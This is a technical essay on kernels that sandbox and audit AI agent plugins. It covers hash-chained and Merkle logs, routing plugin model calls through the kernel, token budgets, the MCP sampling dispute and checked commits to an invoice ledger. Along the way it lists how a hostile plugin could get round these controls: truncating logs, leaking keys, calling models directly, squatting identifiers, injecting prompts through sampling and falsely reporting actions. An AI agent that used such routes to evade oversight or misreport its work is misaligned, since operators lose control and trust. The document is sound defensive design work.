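A deletion at the end of the log is harder to notice than a changed entry. If an attacker deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain ending in 297. As *BioFirewall* explains, every beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a shortened log looks just like an earlier version of itself. The log now shows the invoice as approved but not committed, so a runtime that works out its next step from the log might commit it again. To catch this, a checker needs the latest hash and the number of entries from somewhere the attacker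 cannot reach.

The kernel also has to send out those copies often enough. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, either signs the latest hash periodically or deposits it with a separate trusted service. If the company sent a copy only at midnight, an attacker could delete a payment recorded at 10:00 at any time before midnight, and the copy would match the shortened log. *AuthGuard-R* suggests depositing the hash after every privileged action where the risk is high, and paying a supplier is surely such an action.

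It also matters who holds the copy of the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that customers who use Amazon's cloud audit log must trust Amazon as its operator, and that this trust fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Likewise, if an accounting firm runs an agent for its clients and a client disputes a payment, a hash that only the firm has kept proves very little.

Hashes can't detect an entry that was false when the kernel wrote it. Suppose the invoice reader misreads the total and proposes 1,420 euros. The kernel records that figure correctly and the chain verifies, but the total is still wrong. The entry should therefore state what the kernel observed. It should say "the invoice reader proposed 1,420 euros" rather than "the total of invoice 4812 is 1,420 euros", because the first is true even if the reader made a mistake.

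### PunkGo and the cost of a Merkle log

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor has to recalculate the hash of every later entry. A Merkle tree reduces this work. The kernel hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. In a log of four entries, an auditor who has the root can check entry 1 using only the hash of entry 2 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The auditor never sees the other entries, so an accounting firm could use such a proof to show one client its own record without revealing anyone else's. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

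*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a kernel that keeps such a log for agents on personal computers. (Jing Zhang is not the Zhang who designed Agent libOS.) Only the PunkGo kernel can commit an entry. It checks the actor's permissions, reserves part of a resource budget, checks the request's format, deducts from the budget, appends the entry and returns a receipt.

On a fast desktop computer, the median time per action was about 0.7 ms for reading and 1.3 ms for anything else, and the kernel handled roughly 400 actions a second. Next to a model call, which usually takes seconds, that is negligible. The proofs also stay small, but the time to produce them does not:

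| Entries in the log | Size of a proof | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 128 bytes | 0.03 ms |
| 1,000 | 320 bytes | 1.4 ms |
| 10,000 | 448 bytes | 19 ms |

The current version of PunkGo loads every hash in the tree whenever it commits an entry or produces a proof. Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 entries because filling the log took too long. At 200 invoices a day with 20 records each, the accounts-payable agent would reach that size in 25 days. Loading only the necessary hashes would fix this, so the problem is in PunkGo's code rather than in Merkle trees.

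PunkGo's policy of not recording refusals is harder to defend. If an actor requests something outside its permissions, the kernel rejects the request and writes nothing. Zhang argues that attempts use up the actor's budget, which discourages probing. But in the pipeline Zhang describes, the permission check comes first, and a failure ends the process before the kernel calculates how much to deduct, so these attempts appear to use none of the budget. For a plugin sandbox, refusals are also some of the most useful records. If the invoice reader tries to change a supplier's bank account, the company should know. PunkGo could log refusals as an option, and a kernel for third-party plugins should do so by default, with a limit on the number of entries each plugin can generate.

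Zhang tested tampering by changing the third of five events directly in the database. The event's hash no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed. Zhang excludes attackers with administrator rights, who could stop the kernel, edit the database and rebuild the tree. PunkGo can export signed roots but does not yet publish them.

PunkGo also records what agents claim to have done. An agent runs a command itself, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. The kernel checks that these have the right format, but not that the command ran. A plugin could therefore report a successful backup that never happened, and the kernel would still log the report. When the kernel carries out an action itself, such as entering a payable, it can record the action directly instead of relying on a report.

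Permanent records can conflict with a duty to delete personal data, such as a sole trader's bank account number. Zhang suggests encrypting entries with a separate key for each person or company and destroying the key when the data must be deleted. The hashes cover the encrypted text, so the tree stays valid after the key is destroyed. PunkGo does not do this yet.

### Logos and the transcript that no process owns

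A single writer can also be a single point of failure. If the kernel dies, nothing gets recorded, and any history held only in its memory is lost. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no process should own the record. In their system, Logos, the model loop and the tools are separate processes that exchange messages through a router. The session's transcript is an append-only file. Logos writes a result to the file before notifying the other processes, and if the process running a session dies, a replacement reads the file and continues.

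The experimenters compared Logos with two other arrangements. The single-process reference, DeepSeek Harness, keeps all plugins, sessions and records in one process. The MCP configuration runs tools in separate processes but keeps the session in a host. All three ran the same 200 multi-turn tasks with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The experimenters planned to kill the tool process, or the tool layer in the single-process reference, at the first tool call of each task's second round, and did so in 197 of the 200 tasks. After 60 seconds, a watchdog restarted the tool without its working data, and nobody could repeat an instruction to the agent.

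| | Logos | MCP configuration | Single-process reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that survived | 197 of 197 | 197 of 197 | 0 of 197 |
| Calls to the dead tool | 0 | 1,212 | 189 |
| Records lost | 0 | 0 | 1,293 |
| Calls repeated after recovery | 192 | 125 | 314 |
| Task success with the faults | 60.0% | 53.0% | 21.0% |
| Task success without faults | 82.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

This is strong evidence against keeping everything in one process, although the ban on repeating instructions made the reference's result worse by causing reopened sessions to count as lost. It is much weaker evidence against a single writer. The MCP configuration, in which a host owned the session, also lost no sessions or records. It wasted 1,212 calls because MCP didn't notify the model that the tool had died. When Jia and colleagues made both systems hold calls until the tool returned, task success was 74.5%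 for Logos and 75.0% for the MCP configuration.

The kill also terminated the tool, so the MCP host never had to recover from being killed itself. In a separate trial, Jia and colleagues killed the process running the session at four different points of a tool call, 20 times each. All 80 Logos sessions recovered, which shows the value of a record that remains available after the process writing it has died. L3M is designed to recover in much the same way with a single writer, because its log is stored in Git and a new process can pick it up.

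All of these tests measure fault tolerance. Unlike a killed process, a hostile plugin keeps running and sends plausible messages. Jia and colleagues exclude processes that keep running but misbehave. They also exclude the loss of the whole machine, because Logos does not force each entry to disk. A power cut could therefore remove the last few entries, and even a hash chain would not show that they were missing.

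Logos allows only one writer per identifier, which looks like a defence. When 100 processes tried to register the same identifier at once, the router accepted one and refused the other 99. A plugin therefore cannot register as `payment-runner` while the real one is connected.

The rule leaves most of the gap open. The router enforces it only when a process registers, but the transcript is a file, and any process with write permission can add a line without registering. A plugin might also wait for `payment-runner` to crash, or cause the crash, and claim the identifier before the replacement does. To prevent this, the router would need some proof of identity, such as having started the process itself. A plugin that uses only its own identifier can still write false entries under it.

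A runtime can keep what is useful in Logos without accepting this risk. It can store the log in a file that outlives every process and that only the kernel's user account can write to. If the kernel crashes, a supervisor starts a new one, which reads the log and continues. Until then, the plugins' requests wait, so the payment of invoice 4812 is slightly delayed.

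## Routing a plugin's model calls through the kernel

The kernel can only record the model calls that it makes itself. Suppose a coffee stain covers the total on invoice 4812 and the invoice-reader plugin needs a model to decipher it. If the plugin had an API key and a network connection, it could send the page to a provider and get an answer without involving the kernel.

### What a direct call escapes

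A call that a plugin makes directly to a model does not count against the agent's budget, which is usually a limit on tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and charge for use. The company learns of the call only from the provider's bill, or not at all if the plugin's author supplies the key.

When a plugin calls a model directly, the company also can't choose which model it uses. The company may have tested one model on its own invoices, while the plugin uses a cheaper one that confuses 1 and 7. The call also bypasses the company's data policy, which may allow bank details to go only to a provider that has agreed not to keep them.

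The call is also missing from the records. An auditor who wants to know why the ledger contains 1,240.00 euros finds only that the plugin returned that figure. A replay can reuse the stored result, but nobody can check how the plugin reached it. If the replay reruns the plugin, the plugin calls the model again and may get a different total.

### A mediated call from request to reply

With mediation, the plugin sends the kernel a request like this one:

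```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 6, "method": "model.complete",
 "params": {"task": "t-81", "purpose": "read-smudged-page",
            "prompt": "Read the total on this page. Digits only.",
            "attachments": ["page-2"], "max_output": 200}}
```

After the size, schema, identity, capability and rate checks that every request goes through, the kernel takes seven steps.

1. It looks up the purpose. The company has approved `read-smudged-page` for this plugin, with a list of models and a token limit. The kernel refuses any purpose that the company has not approved.
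2. It builds the prompt from the plugin's question and page 2. It adds no conversation history and gives the model no tools. If the data policy requires masking, the kernel does it here.
3. It chooses a permitted model. The plugin may state a preference, but the company's list decides.
4. It reserves tokens from the budget. If the page and the question take up to 1,600 tokens and the answer up to 200, it reserves 1,800.
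5. It writes the request to the log and calls the provider, adding the key itself.
6. It records the full reply, the model's name and the tokens used, and releases the rest of the reservation.
7. It sends the plugin the text of the reply, without any account details.

The plugin chooses the purpose label, so a hijacked plugin can write `read-smudged-page` and ask for something else. It still gets only a permitted model, the pages it already had and 200 tokens of output. The label is mainly useful for setting separate limits and for seeing later what a plugin used its tokens for.

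### Reserving tokens

Suppose the agent has 10,000 tokens left for the day when two invoices arrive together. The plugin sends two model requests, A and B, each of which may use up to 8,000 input and output tokens combined. A kernel might check each request against the balance and subtract the tokens used only when the reply arrives. Model calls take seconds, so B arrives while A is still running.

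| Event | Check only | Check and reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Before either request | 10,000 left | 10,000 available |
| A arrives | 8,000 fits, so A starts; still 10,000 left | A starts; 8,000 reserved, 2,000 available |
| B arrives | 8,000 fits, so B starts; still 10,000 left | 8,000 does not fit, so B waits |
| A finishes, having used 8,000 | 2,000 left | 2,000 available; the kernel refuses B |
| B finishes, having used 8,000 | 6,000 overspent | B never ran |

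Both checks in the middle column were correct when the kernel made them. The mistake was to leave A's possible spending out of the balance that B saw. The kernel should instead calculate

available = limit − spent − reserved

and treat the comparison and the reservation as one indivisible step. If two threads could both read 10,000 before either reserved anything, the same overspending would return.

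The overspending also grows with the number of simultaneous requests. In *MCP Sampling When Your Tools Need to Think*, Jones describes a tool that stages a debate and makes 19 model calls per run: nine for opinions, nine for votes and one for a synthesis. If a tool sent nine requests of 8,000 tokens at once, a kernel that only checked the balance could let it spend 72,000 tokens when 10,000 remained.

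The kernel reserves each call's maximum, but most calls use less. If A had used only 1,500 tokens, the kernel would have released 6,500, leaving 8,500 available, and B could have started after a short wait. If A had used 5,000, B would have had to retry with a lower limit.

A reservation is reliable only if something enforces the token limit it is based on. In OpenClaw's model call, `maxTokens` is a hint that some providers and command-line tools may ignore. Where the limit might be ignored, the kernel should reserve the most the model can produce, or choose a model whose provider enforces the limit. Reasoning tokens usually count as output, so the limit has to cover them too.

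If the kernel crashes during a call, or the provider doesn't report the usage, the kernel should count the whole reservation as spent until the actual usage is known. A budget that covers several models should be measured in money, because the same number of tokens can cost many times more on one model than on another.

### Model calls in OpenClaw and Hermes

OpenClaw and Hermes both make model calls on behalf of plugins. In OpenClaw, a plugin calls `api.runtime.llm.complete` with its messages, a purpose and optional settings. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin runtime model helpers*, the host prepares the model and the login, and the result includes the provider, model and agent, with token counts and an estimated cost where available. A stricter mode accepts exactly one user message, starts with a fresh context and gives the model no tools. If the configured agent runtime does not support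 this mode, the call fails before it reaches a model.

The Hermes equivalent is `ctx.llm`. By default, a plugin in either system gets the same model the host would use, and it needs the operator's consent to select a different one.

| What the plugin wants to choose | OpenClaw setting | Hermes setting |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `allowModelOverride` | `allow_model_override` |
| Provider | Apparently the same, since the model's name includes the provider | `allow_provider_override` |
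| Stored login | `allowAuthProfileOverride` in the strict mode; otherwise part of the model override | `allow_profile_override` |
| Another agent | `allowAgentIdOverride` | `allow_agent_id_override` |

Operators can also limit the choice to a list of models. OpenClaw has a second list, `allowedCompletionModels`, that applies to every call, including those that use the default model. This second list suits a data policy better, because a default model can violate the policy too. In an ordinary OpenClaw call, a plugin with permission to choose a model can also choose which stored login is billed for it (third row of the table).

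Hermes plugins seem to have a way around the rules on choosing a provider and model. A plugin can register a task, such as `classifier`, with a default provider and model, and send its calls through that task. These defaults apply until the operator sets others, which is hard to reconcile with Nous Research's statement that a plugin the operator has never configured cannot pick its own provider or model. The operator can at least see the task in the model settings.

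Hermes may also change the destination. If the user's model cannot read images, Hermes sends an image to the configured vision model, and if the provider is overloaded, Hermes tries a fallback. Either change could send the smudged page of invoice 4812 to a provider that the company's data policy forbids, so a kernel should check the policy again for each attempt.

Hermes logs one line per call with the plugin, provider, model, purpose and token totals. These lines show which plugin is spending the money, but they can't be used to replay a call because they omit the prompt and the reply. Hermes leaves plugins to limit their own spending, and Nous Research advises plugin authors not to call the model for every incoming message without considering the expense. That advice won't stop a hostile plugin, or a buggy one that gets into a loop.

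Hermes limits `ctx.side_question`, which lets a plugin ask the session's own agent a question, more strictly. The call gives the model the whole conversation, including the agent's memory, so the plugin must declare the permission in its manifest and the user must grant it. After each user turn, Hermes issues one token, shared by all plugins, that permits a single question and expires after 60 seconds or when the next turn starts. The call cannot run tools. These limits control spending well but do little to protect confidentiality, because a plugin can use a single question to ask for every bank account mentioned in the session.

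### A shared process undoes the protection

OpenClaw's native plugins run inside its process. The page that describes `llm.complete` also describes `modelAuth.getApiKeyForModel`, which gives a plugin the provider's API key. Plugins that connect OpenClaw to a new provider presumably need this function, but any other plugin can also use it to get the key and call the provider directly, with no stated purpose, attribution or list of permitted models.

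Hermes doesn't give plugins a key through `ctx.llm`, but it loads and runs their Python code itself. It keeps its credentials in `~/.hermes/auth.json` or in environment variables, and a plugin with the same access as Hermes can read both. The plugin could presumably also import `call_llm()`, the function underneath `ctx.llm`, and skip the checks on overrides.

In both systems, routing model calls through the kernel helps honest plugins but does not restrain hostile ones. Plugin authors don't have to manage keys, users can switch models without reconfiguring every plugin, and operators can see who is spending what.

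The same interface can later become part of a real boundary. Hermes already accepts a similar request as a JSON-RPC message, `llm.oneshot`, from a plugin's web and desktop pages. A confined plugin could send such a message over its pipe. The message's `redact` option masks secrets in the input before it reaches the model. In a kernel for untrusted plugins, the company's policy should control the masking, because a hostile plugin would leave the option out.

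### Closing the other routes to a model

To force a plugin's model calls through the kernel, the runtime has to keep the model API key out of the sandbox and block the plugin's network access, for example with an empty network namespace.

Existing plugins often use a provider's library, which expects to make web requests, and a proxy can support them without a rewrite. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators of its coding agent Claude Code, describes a container with no network and a single socket that leads to a proxy outside. The `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting directs model requests to a local port, and a small relay passes them to the socket. The proxy receives each request unencrypted, adds the API key and forwards it to the provider.

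Even if the key is hidden from the plugin, a proxy that adds it to every request lets the plugin call any model, any number of times, at the company's expense. The proxy has to check the purpose, prompt, model and budget as the kernel would, and record the result. Each plugin also needs its own socket so that the kernel can charge the right plugin's budget.

General web proxies are less suitable. A program that uses the `HTTPS_PROXY` setting sends its traffic through an encrypted tunnel, so the proxy can see the destination but cannot add a key, read the prompt or count tokens unless it decrypts the traffic, which requires installing its certificate in the sandbox. Some programs ignore the setting, as those using `fetch()` in Node.js do by default. Their requests fail if the sandbox has no network, but connect directly if it relies on the setting alone.

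Even with good enforcement, some routes to a model remain:

- A permitted site may itself offer a model or forward requests to one. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox can send data to any domain on the proxy's list, and that it may reach others by disguising the destination, because the proxy goes by the host name that the client supplies. For a plugin that needs exchange rates, the kernel can close this gap by offering a method that takes a currency and a date and fetches the rate itself.
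- A model server may run on the same machine. OpenClaw can start one for a plugin, which then sends its requests to the server directly. Local model servers often require no key, so the sandbox has to block local ports and sockets too.
- The plugin may contain a small model. A model with a billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 500 MB. It would barely fit under the invoice reader's 512 MB limit, but smaller ones would fit easily.
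- The plugin can put a question in its ordinary output and let the agent's main model answer it, since that output goes into the next prompt.

A model running inside the plugin is the least worrying of these. The company only has to supply processor time, and the data stays in the sandbox. The kernel cannot monitor how the plugin arrived at a total, but this is also true when the plugin uses ordinary code.

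### The dispute over MCP sampling

MCP has supported mediated model calls, which it calls "sampling", since November 2024. The server, here the plugin, asks the client to run a prompt on the client's model, so the server needs no API key. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) leaves the choice of model to the client and recommends that a person be able to view, edit or reject each request.

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP deprecates sampling and tells developers to use providers' interfaces directly. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the guide to MCP's TypeScript library, says the server should make the call with its own key. Sampling still works, and the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 is the earliest that may remove it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026).

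Van Gent (2026) explains the deprecation in the proposal SEP-2577, *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. Van Gent argues that sampling is hard to implement properly because a client needs human approval, model selection, security measures and support for loops in which the model uses tools. Few clients support sampling, and servers can call a model provider directly. Van Gent also expects deprecation to improve security, since attackers can use sampling for prompt injection and data theft.

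The evidence for low adoption is good. In *The Lowest Common Denominator Trap*, Azzam (2025) found support for sampling in GitHub Copilot for VS Code and in Amp, but not in Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Goose. Azzam was promoting a workaround for this problem, but *Sampling with tools*, the Model Context Protocol proposal that added tools to sampling, also mentions low adoption. The security concern is real too. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, warns that a malicious server can use sampling to plant lasting instructions and trigger hidden tool calls.

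Supporters of sampling worry about the alternative, in which servers have their own model access. Vaz, in *Beyond Tools and Resources*, points out that every such server needs credentials, billing and rate limits, and that users cannot see, edit or reject what it sends. Jones adds that with sampling, a server automatically switches models when the user does. MCP's introduction to clients still says sampling gives the client ["complete control of user permissions and security measures"].

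Much of this disagreement depends on who runs the server. If another company runs it on its own machines, the server already has a network connection and can have its own keys, so the client cannot stop it from calling a model. For such servers, the deprecation makes sense, because sampling gives the client very little control and adds a way to attack it.

The invoice reader runs on the company's machine, in a sandbox without a key or network access. To follow the new advice, the company would have to grant both, which the kernel denied when it checked the plugin's manifest. Van Gent concludes that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. That is true of the protocol, which loses a feature that attackers could use, but not of a sandbox that the operator has to open. The complexity also remains, because an untrusted plugin that calls the model directly has to choose the model, limit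 the spending and protect the data itself.

Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, objects to sampling for a different reason: it leaves unclear whether the server or the client is responsible for the model, the cost and the company's policy. In Park's main alternative, the server returns the necessary context and a suggested prompt, and the host makes the model call. The invoice reader would return the smudged page with a question, the kernel would send them to a permitted model, and a second tool call would give the plugin the answer. The kernel can thus mediate model calls without sampling. This works well for one or two questions but would be tedious for a tool like Jones's debate, which makes 19 calls.

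### What multi round-trip requests still allow

The July revision also changed how sampling works. Because only clients can now send requests, a server that wants a model call ends the tool call early and lists what it needs. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows this in response to three kinds of client request, including tool calls. The invoice reader's answer to the `read_invoice` call could look like this:

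```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "input_required",
   "inputRequests": {
     "total": {
       "method": "sampling/createMessage",
       "params": {
         "messages": [{"role": "user", "content": {
           "type": "text",
           "text": "The scan reads 1.24O,OO. Which amount is it?"}}],
         "maxTokens": 200}}},
   "requestState": "page-2-done"}}
```

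If the kernel approves the request, it makes the model call under its own rules. It then calls `read_invoice` again with a new request number, the model's answer under the name `total`, and the `requestState` string unchanged. The plugin uses the string to resume where it stopped, so it does not have to keep the first call open.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a server may request sampling only if the client has declared support for it. A hostile plugin can ignore that rule, but the kernel can refuse the request, and servers must not assume that a client will grant it. The client may also change or ignore the plugin's system prompt, but it must respect `maxTokens`, which gives the kernel a firmer basis for a reservation than OpenClaw's hint.

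The protocol does not limit the number of rounds. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) advises servers to count the rounds and stop at a sensible maximum. When the server is an untrusted plugin, the kernel has to count them instead. Since every retry has a new request number, the kernel should count by task, so that all rounds for `t-81` share one limit and one budget.

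A runtime that already supports sampling can keep it in this form for now if the kernel applies the same seven steps to each embedded request. New runtimes should not rely on sampling, because it may be removed from the protocol in 2027. They can define their own method, such as `model.complete`, for plugins that need several model calls, and use Park's arrangement for ordinary MCP tools.

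## Letting plugins propose changes to domain state and the kernel commit them

The invoice reader has proposed a payable of 1,240.00 euros for invoice 4812, and the kernel has stored the proposal as `p-5520` without changing the ledger. Before committing the proposal, the kernel checks it against information the plugin does not have, such as the other invoices in the ledger and the company's approval rules. If the proposal fails these checks, the kernel does not have to undo any changes to the ledger.

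### The checks before a commit

Suppose the ledger has held an entry for this invoice, `e-311`, since the PDF arrived, and every committed change raises the entry's version number by one. The entry was at version 7 when the kernel opened the plugin's task, `t-81`. The kernel turns the plugin's request into a patch, which is a list of edits to named fields:

```json
{"proposal": "p-5520", "plugin": "invoice-reader", "task": "t-81",
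 "base_version": 7,
 "patch": [{"op": "add", "path": "/entries/e-311/payable",
            "value": {"supplier": "Nordlicht Papier GmbH",
                      "invoice": "4812", "total": "1240.00",
                      "currency": "EUR", "due": "2026-12-31"}}]}
```

The kernel fills in `base_version` from its own notes on the task. It then takes seven steps.

1. **Permitted fields.** The kernel compares each path with the list of fields this plugin may change. The list includes the payable but not the supplier's bank account. In JSON Patch, the standard format used here, `add` overwrites a field that already exists, so the kernel also checks that the entry has no payable yet.
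2. **Schema.** The kernel applies the patch to a temporary copy of the entry and checks the result. The earlier schema check covered only the plugin's message.
3. **Business rules.** The supplier must be on the company's list, for example, and the month's payables must stay within budget.
4. **Current version.** The kernel compares version 7 with the entry's version now.
5. **Duplicates.** The kernel looks for a proposal it has already handled under the same identifier, and for an existing payable with the same supplier and invoice number.
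6. **Human approval.** If the company requires a second person's approval, the proposal waits. The approver should see the scan and the change as the kernel computed it, not the plugin's description of it.
7. **Commit.** In one database transaction, the kernel writes the payable, raises the version to 8, and stores the outcome and the record. If any part fails, none of it takes effect.

An approval can take hours, and the ledger may change in the meantime, so the kernel has to repeat steps 3 to 5 inside the final transaction. Otherwise two proposals could each pass the budget rule but together exceed the budget.

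A single transaction can cover both the ledger and the record only if they are in the same database. If the tamper-evident log is a separate file, the kernel can store the record in a table beside the ledger and copy it to the log afterwards. If a crash interrupts the copy, the record is still in the table and can be copied later. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a kernel design for long-lived agents, also commits the new state, the outcome and a receipt in one transaction.

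### Three proposals for invoice 4812

Three things could go wrong with this proposal. It could arrive late, after someone else has updated the entry to version 8. The plugin could resend it twice because it never received an answer. Or the proposal could be well-formed but contain the wrong amount.

| Check | Arrives after version 8 | Sent again, twice | Has 1,420.00 instead of 1,240.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
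| Known identifier | New | Found; the kernel repeats its earlier answer | New |
| Permitted fields | Passes | Not needed | Passes |
| Schema | Passes | Not needed | Passes |
| Business rules | Passes | Not needed | Passes, unless a rule compares the total with an order |
| Current version | Fails | Not needed | Passes |
| Same supplier and invoice number | Not reached | Not needed | Passes |
| Human approval | Not reached | Not needed | Passes, unless the approver checks the scan |
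| Effect on the ledger | None | Still one payable | Probably a wrong payable |

While the plugin is working, a clerk replaces the scan with a corrected invoice for 1,190.00 euros, which moves the entry to version 8. The plugin's proposal for 1,240.00 euros, based on the old scan, then arrives. It is well formed and breaks no rule, so only the version check stops it. The kernel refuses the proposal and opens a new task with the new scan.

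If the clerk had only added a comment, the refusal would have been unnecessary. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes three conditions that a commit can check. A global version check rejects the proposal if anything has changed, which would happen constantly at 200 invoices a day. A read-set check rejects it only if something the proposal was based on has changed. A predicate check tests whether a condition still holds, such as "the scan is still the one the plugin read".

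*Global Coherence* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which the read-set check produces the same result as if the agents had taken turns: every proposal records everything it depended on, every write advances a version number, and the check and the write happen as one step. The paper calls the first condition the hard one for LLM agents. It is easier to meet for a sandboxed plugin, because the plugin gets its data through the kernel, which can record what the plugin reads. That record still misses anything the plugin cached during an earlier task.

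Suppose the kernel commits `p-5520` and crashes before replying. After the restart, the plugin sends the request twice more. The kernel should recognize both copies and answer "committed" each time, a property called idempotency.

The kernel has to look up the identifier as soon as it has authenticated the sender. By the time a retry arrives, the first commit has already moved the entry to version 8 and used up the plugin's one-use capability. If the kernel waited until step 5 to look up the identifier, it would refuse the retry, and the plugin would wrongly treat its proposal as failed. *Beyond Memory* checks for an earlier outcome right after authentication, and again inside the transaction in case another retry has finished first. It can also report an identifier conflict, which presumably covers a request that reuses an identifier with different content.

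*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the identifier as a hash of the agent, the type of action, the content and a time period. If the period were an hour, a request sent at 10:59 and repeated at 11:00 would get two identifiers, and the action could happen twice. If two identical payments were both intended within the same hour, they would share an identifier, and the second would never go out. Using the task number `t-81` as the identifier avoids both problems if each task allows only one payable.

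A hostile plugin might evade the identifier by waiting for a new task, for instance when the supplier emails the same PDF again. The rule against a second payable with the same supplier and invoice number would still block the duplicate, unless the plugin also misreports the invoice number.

If a plugin misreads a total on a scanned page, its proposal can still be well-formed and based on the current version of the state. The kernel can then catch the error only by comparing the total with a second source, such as a purchase order or an independent reading of the same page, or by having a person check the scan. Approval adds very little protection if the approver sees only the plugin's figure.

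### Write contracts in PatchBoard

PatchBoard, a multi-agent system by Zhang and colleagues, is the most thoroughly tested example of this design. Its changes are proposed by LLM-driven workers, but a plugin could replace a worker without changing the kernel.

At the start of each task, a model called the Architect writes a blueprint. It defines the structure of the shared data, which fields each worker may read and write, how much of the data each worker sees, and which committed changes start which workers. A worker's write contract lists the fields it may write. For example, a worker that collects evidence may append items to the evidence list but may not change a claim's status, because that field belongs to the verifier.

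Workers can use three patch operations: `add` to create new objects, `replace` to change fields assigned to them, and `test` to check whether a field still has an expected value. If a test fails, the kernel rejects the whole patch. PatchBoard turns off destructive operations such as `remove` by default and can enable them only for privileged roles.

The kernel is deterministic, so it always makes the same decision given the same patch and data. It never uses a model to judge whether a change is acceptable. For each accepted patch, it records the worker, the event that started it, a hash of the worker's input, the patch, and a hash of the result. It also counts invalid patches, edits that change nothing, and edits that restore an earlier state, and it can stop a worker that keeps producing them.

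A kernel for untrusted plugins would have to change two parts of this design. The worker decides whether to include a `test`, so a careless or hostile worker can leave it out. The kernel should add the version check itself. The Architect is a bigger concern because it writes the permissions from the user's request, and the kernel checks only that their structure is valid. A company should have its own staff write the invoice reader's contract once, so that no text in a request can widen its permissions.

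### PatchBoard's experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as putting a clean apple on the dining table. They ran 126 games five times each, with a limit of 20 steps, and tested two other multi-agent frameworks on the same games with the same model, Qwen-plus.

| System | Episodes solved | Tokens per solved episode |
|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | 533 of 630 (84.6%) | 45,500 |
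| Flock | 388 of 630 (61.6%) | 64,200 |
| LangGraph | 194 of 630 (30.8%) | 368,300 |

Checking proposals evidently need not make agents less capable, but the commit checks explain only part of PatchBoard's performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time, success fell about as much without the limited views of the data as without the patches and schemas. Workers also did best with the smallest view tested. PatchBoard may therefore perform better partly because its workers have less to read.

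The fault-injection test is more relevant to a plugin boundary. Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and into two versions of a blackboard, a shared memory that every worker can write to. The first four rows show how often the fault got into the shared data, and the last row shows how often the system stopped a worker stuck in a loop.

| Injected fault | Plain blackboard | Blackboard with structured JSON | PatchBoard |
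|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong path or type | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Unauthorized write | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |
| Endless loop stopped | 12% | 39% | 96% |

In the second column, more than half of the unauthorized writes still got through, so structured data alone does little against them. The three zeros are expected, because a correct kernel refuses such patches by rule. They mainly confirm that the code works on the faults its developers thought of. The 43% reflects the same problem as the wrong amount on invoice 4812. In a separate test on 240 factual questions, Flock made fewer unsupported claims than PatchBoard, with similar accuracy.

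### What the theorems about Agentic Redux guarantee

While PatchBoard's evidence comes from tests, *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives proofs for a similar architecture called Agentic Redux. Each agent sees only its own slice of the data and sends proposals to a "meta-agent", which is not a language model but a fixed checklist of invariants, or statements that must always be true of the data.

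Sterling's example is a budget of $100,000. Agent A proposes to spend $45,000 and agent B $60,000. Each proposal fits the budget by itself, but together they come to $105,000. Databases have the same problem, known as write skew. The meta-agent catches it by applying one proposal at a time and checking the budget against all the resulting data. A version check on each agent's own entry would not catch it, because A and B change different entries.

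The first theorem is that if the data satisfies every invariant at the start, it still does after every later step, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. A language model directed by Sterling wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs, but the main argument is short. Only an approval can change the data, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only if the resulting data satisfies every invariant. The second theorem is that each decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds entries, and entries never change. The entry for a refusal identifies the invariant that failed.

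These guarantees cover deliberately hostile proposals, which makes them useful for plugins. They also depend on several conditions:

- The invariants must express the company's actual policy. If nobody wrote a rule about duplicate invoices, the theorem holds and the company pays twice.
- Each invariant sees only the resulting data. A rule such as "nobody may change the bank account on an approved payable" compares two moments, so the data must also contain the account as approved. PatchBoard's rules can use the old data and the patch as well.
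- The meta-agent stops at the first invariant that fails, which may either reject the proposal or send it to a person. If a rule that asks a person comes first, that person may receive a proposal that a later rule would have rejected outright. Rules that reject should therefore come first.
- A person who decides an escalated case may break the invariants. Sterling's proofs for this version require that the person's decisions preserve them, and that all other activity stops until the person decides.

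The pause suits Sterling's field, billing for medical drug tests, where staff wait for a doctor's decision anyway. An accounts department can't freeze its ledger while waiting for a manager's approval, so it has to let other work continue and repeat the checks before committing the change. The theorems describe a mathematical model of the system. Sterling expects real software to have bugs and recommends a separate monitoring layer around each agent.

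### Trying a change on a fork

Some bad changes satisfy every written rule and cause trouble only when another program reads them. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared log that lets an agent try its writes on a fork, an isolated copy that takes few resources to create. The fork keeps receiving new entries from the main log, but readers of the main log do not see the agent's writes. After a check, the system either promotes the fork to main log or deletes it.

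The kernel can check a proposed change by doing a trial run of the program that will use the data. For invoice 4812, the kernel could create a fork with the new payable and, in that fork, run the program that prepares the evening's payments. If that program crashed or doubled a payment, the kernel would delete the fork.

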